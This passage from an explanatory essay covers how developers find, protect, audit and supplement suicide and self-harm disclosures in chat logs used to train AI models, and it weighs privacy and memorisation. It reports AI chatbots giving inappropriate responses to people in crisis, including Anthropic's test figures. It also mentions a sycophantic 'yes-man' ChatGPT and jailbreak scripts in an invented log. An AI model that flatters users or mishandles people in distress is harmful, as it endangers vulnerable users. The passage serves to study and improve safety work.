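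Later steps can't recover conversations that the first screening step misses. The screening model used by Sharma and colleagues kept almost 90% of relevant conversations, and the rest were lost before the careful rating began. Live systems may miss cases too. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports a test in which the non-profit Common Sense Media held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from more than a dozen teenage accounts. Alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. The test was small and can't show whether the system failed to recognise danger or failed to send the alert.

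A developer will also struggle to confirm that a classifier has a sensitivity of 95%. The five missed disclosures in the table are among almost 99,000 unflagged prompts, and someone who read 1,000 of those at random would probably find none. The developer can instead run two different detectors and use the overlap between their results to estimate the total number of disclosures. If one finds 80 disclosures, the other finds 70, and 56 appear in both lists, the estimated total is $80\times70/56=100$. This assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. If both miss the same indirect messages, the true total is higher.

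The classifier should read the whole conversation, even though this takes more compute, because a classifier that reads only the last message misses earlier warning signs. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use such signs when it interprets a later request, and reports a 50% improvement in safe responses to long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

### Protected strata and audits of what was discarded

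Once the disclosures have labels, the developer can put them in a protected stratum, a group with a minimum size that other steps must preserve. With only 100 disclosures, the developer should keep them all. Quotas based on error, as in DRoP, are harder to apply to such a small group. If the developer holds back 30 disclosures for testing and the model answers 20% of them badly, the standard error of that estimate is about seven percentage points. Holding back 30 also leaves only 70 for training.

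A stratum also needs good answers, and experts don't always agree on them. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its work on sensitive conversations by writing ideal responses and rating the model's. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If a developer has just one clinician judge each answer, giving the stratum more weight will partly reinforce that clinician's habits.

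For a group as small as the disclosures, not merging at all is simpler than setting a stricter merging threshold. The one exception is when the same person sends the same text twice in the same context. Deduplication saves work roughly in proportion to the number of prompts it removes, and disclosures are only 0.1% of the log, so merging them could save at most about 0.1% of the work. The exemption shouldn't extend to every prompt that a safety classifier flags. If it covered the 2,000 jailbreaks in the invented log, every copy of the script would stay, even though only the requests inside them need protecting.

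The classifier still misses some disclosures, so it makes sense to audit the discarded prompts. If the pipeline has discarded 60,000 prompts, including 70 disclosures, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of the discards at random has about a 31% chance of finding no disclosures. Finding none would prove little, because it is consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%, or 180 disclosures among the discards, which is more than the whole log contains.

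Running a classifier over the discarded prompts finds far more real disclosures than a random sample of the same size. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, it would flag about 666 prompts, of which 66 or 67 would be real disclosures. A random sample of 666 would contain fewer than one on average. But if the developer used the same classifier to label the log at the start, it will miss the same prompts again, so the audit should use a different model or different instructions.

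An audit is more useful if the pipeline records which step removed each prompt. If the safety filter removed 40 of the 70 lost disclosures, the developer knows what to fix. Comparing the number of prompts in each language before and after every step takes even less work, because nobody has to read the messages. This comparison would show if filtering by a quality score had removed half the English prompts and nine tenths of those in Quechua.

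### Prompts written for the purpose

Even a perfect pipeline can't find more than 100 disclosures in the invented log, so filling a quota of 1,220 would require over 1,100 new ones. Clinicians, people who have been through a crisis, or a language model could write them.

The main objection to artificial prompts is that they may not resemble what people in distress write. A model asked to write a suicidal person's message may well produce a clear, grammatical statement of despair. Real messages can be jokes, fragments or practical questions, and the important part may come after an hour of talk about something else.

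Anthropic's tests give some reason to take this seriously. The table shows how often two versions of Claude responded appropriately in three tests about suicide and self-harm:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single artificial messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Test conversations with several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Real conversations that an older model had begun | 36% | 91% |

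The two models scored almost equally well on single artificial messages, but 55 percentage points apart when they had to continue real conversations. Who wrote the messages wasn't the only difference between the tests, because the real conversations included replies from older models, some of them inappropriate, and the new model had to change course partway through. Anthropic says that this test is harder by design and doesn't measure how Claude responds from the start of a conversation. The middle row suggests that length matters too. Still, a developer who tested only with single artificial messages would have concluded that Opus 4.1 had little room to improve.

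High scores in simulated conversations deserve the same caution. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The improvement may be real, but the remaining 1% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails actual users.

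These are tests of trained models, so they don't show that artificial prompts are bad training material. Some evidence suggests that targeted training carries over to real traffic. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in live use. But the company introduced other safeguards at about the same time, measured the change itself, and doesn't say how many of the training prompts were artificial.

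A developer can make artificial prompts more realistic by asking for misspellings, mixed languages, indirect hints and long conversations in which the danger emerges late. To check the result, the developer could train a classifier to tell artificial disclosures from real ones, much as Suh and Chang trained classifiers to tell chat datasets apart. If the classifier succeeds easily, the features it relies on show what the writers should change. With only a few dozen real examples, it might rely on incidental differences in topic, so someone would have to check which features it had learned.

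### Memorising and privacy

Training a model repeatedly on the same few real disclosures may lead it to memorise them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is not directly trained to reproduce the user's message, but it does learn to produce any private details that the answer repeats ("It sounds as though you're afraid Danny will find out"). In reinforcement learning, a developer can penalise needless repetition of personal details.

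Paraphrasing reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it. Suppose a developer uses an answer and 13 paraphrases of it. At the rates Shilov and colleagues measured for paraphrases, the model would memorise these 14 versions about as much as 2.7 to 5.4 exact copies, though the figures for chat answers could be quite different. Writing several substantially different answers would also help prevent another kind of memorisation, in which the model gives everyone the same stock paragraph and one country's helpline number.

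Privacy is the harder objection, because the prompts developers most want to keep are often the ones people would least like a stranger to read. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2025 at 29. She had confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist named Harry, and neither her parents nor her own therapist knew she was suicidal. Her mother later chose to share the conversation with NPR. Most people in such a position have not chosen to share their conversations, and agreeing to a company's terms of service is weak evidence that they would.

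Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy, since a rare combination of events can still identify someone. The base-rate problem makes the privacy risk worse. To find 95 disclosures among the flagged prompts in the invented log, reviewers would also read 999 messages from people who were never in danger, some of them private for other reasons.

Leaving all such conversations out could also harm people who later write similar messages to the next model, because they would get worse answers. That is a good reason to learn from these conversations, but it doesn't require training a model on their exact words. Software can count disclosures and check where the pipeline loses them without showing anyone the text. People can write new prompts from a general description of what a group of disclosures has in common, as long as the group is large enough that the description doesn't fit just one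 person.

OpenAI already does something similar for live conversations. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. The notes are still sensitive, but they contain much less than a transcript.

Consent is the best basis for using the original words. The real conversations in Anthropic's test came from users who had shared them through a feedback button, and Anthropic stored them anonymously. People who press that button probably differ from those who don't, and someone in a crisis may be the least likely to think of pressing it. Donated conversations will therefore be few and unrepresentative. A developer could reserve them for testing and train mainly on prompts that people have written for the purpose.
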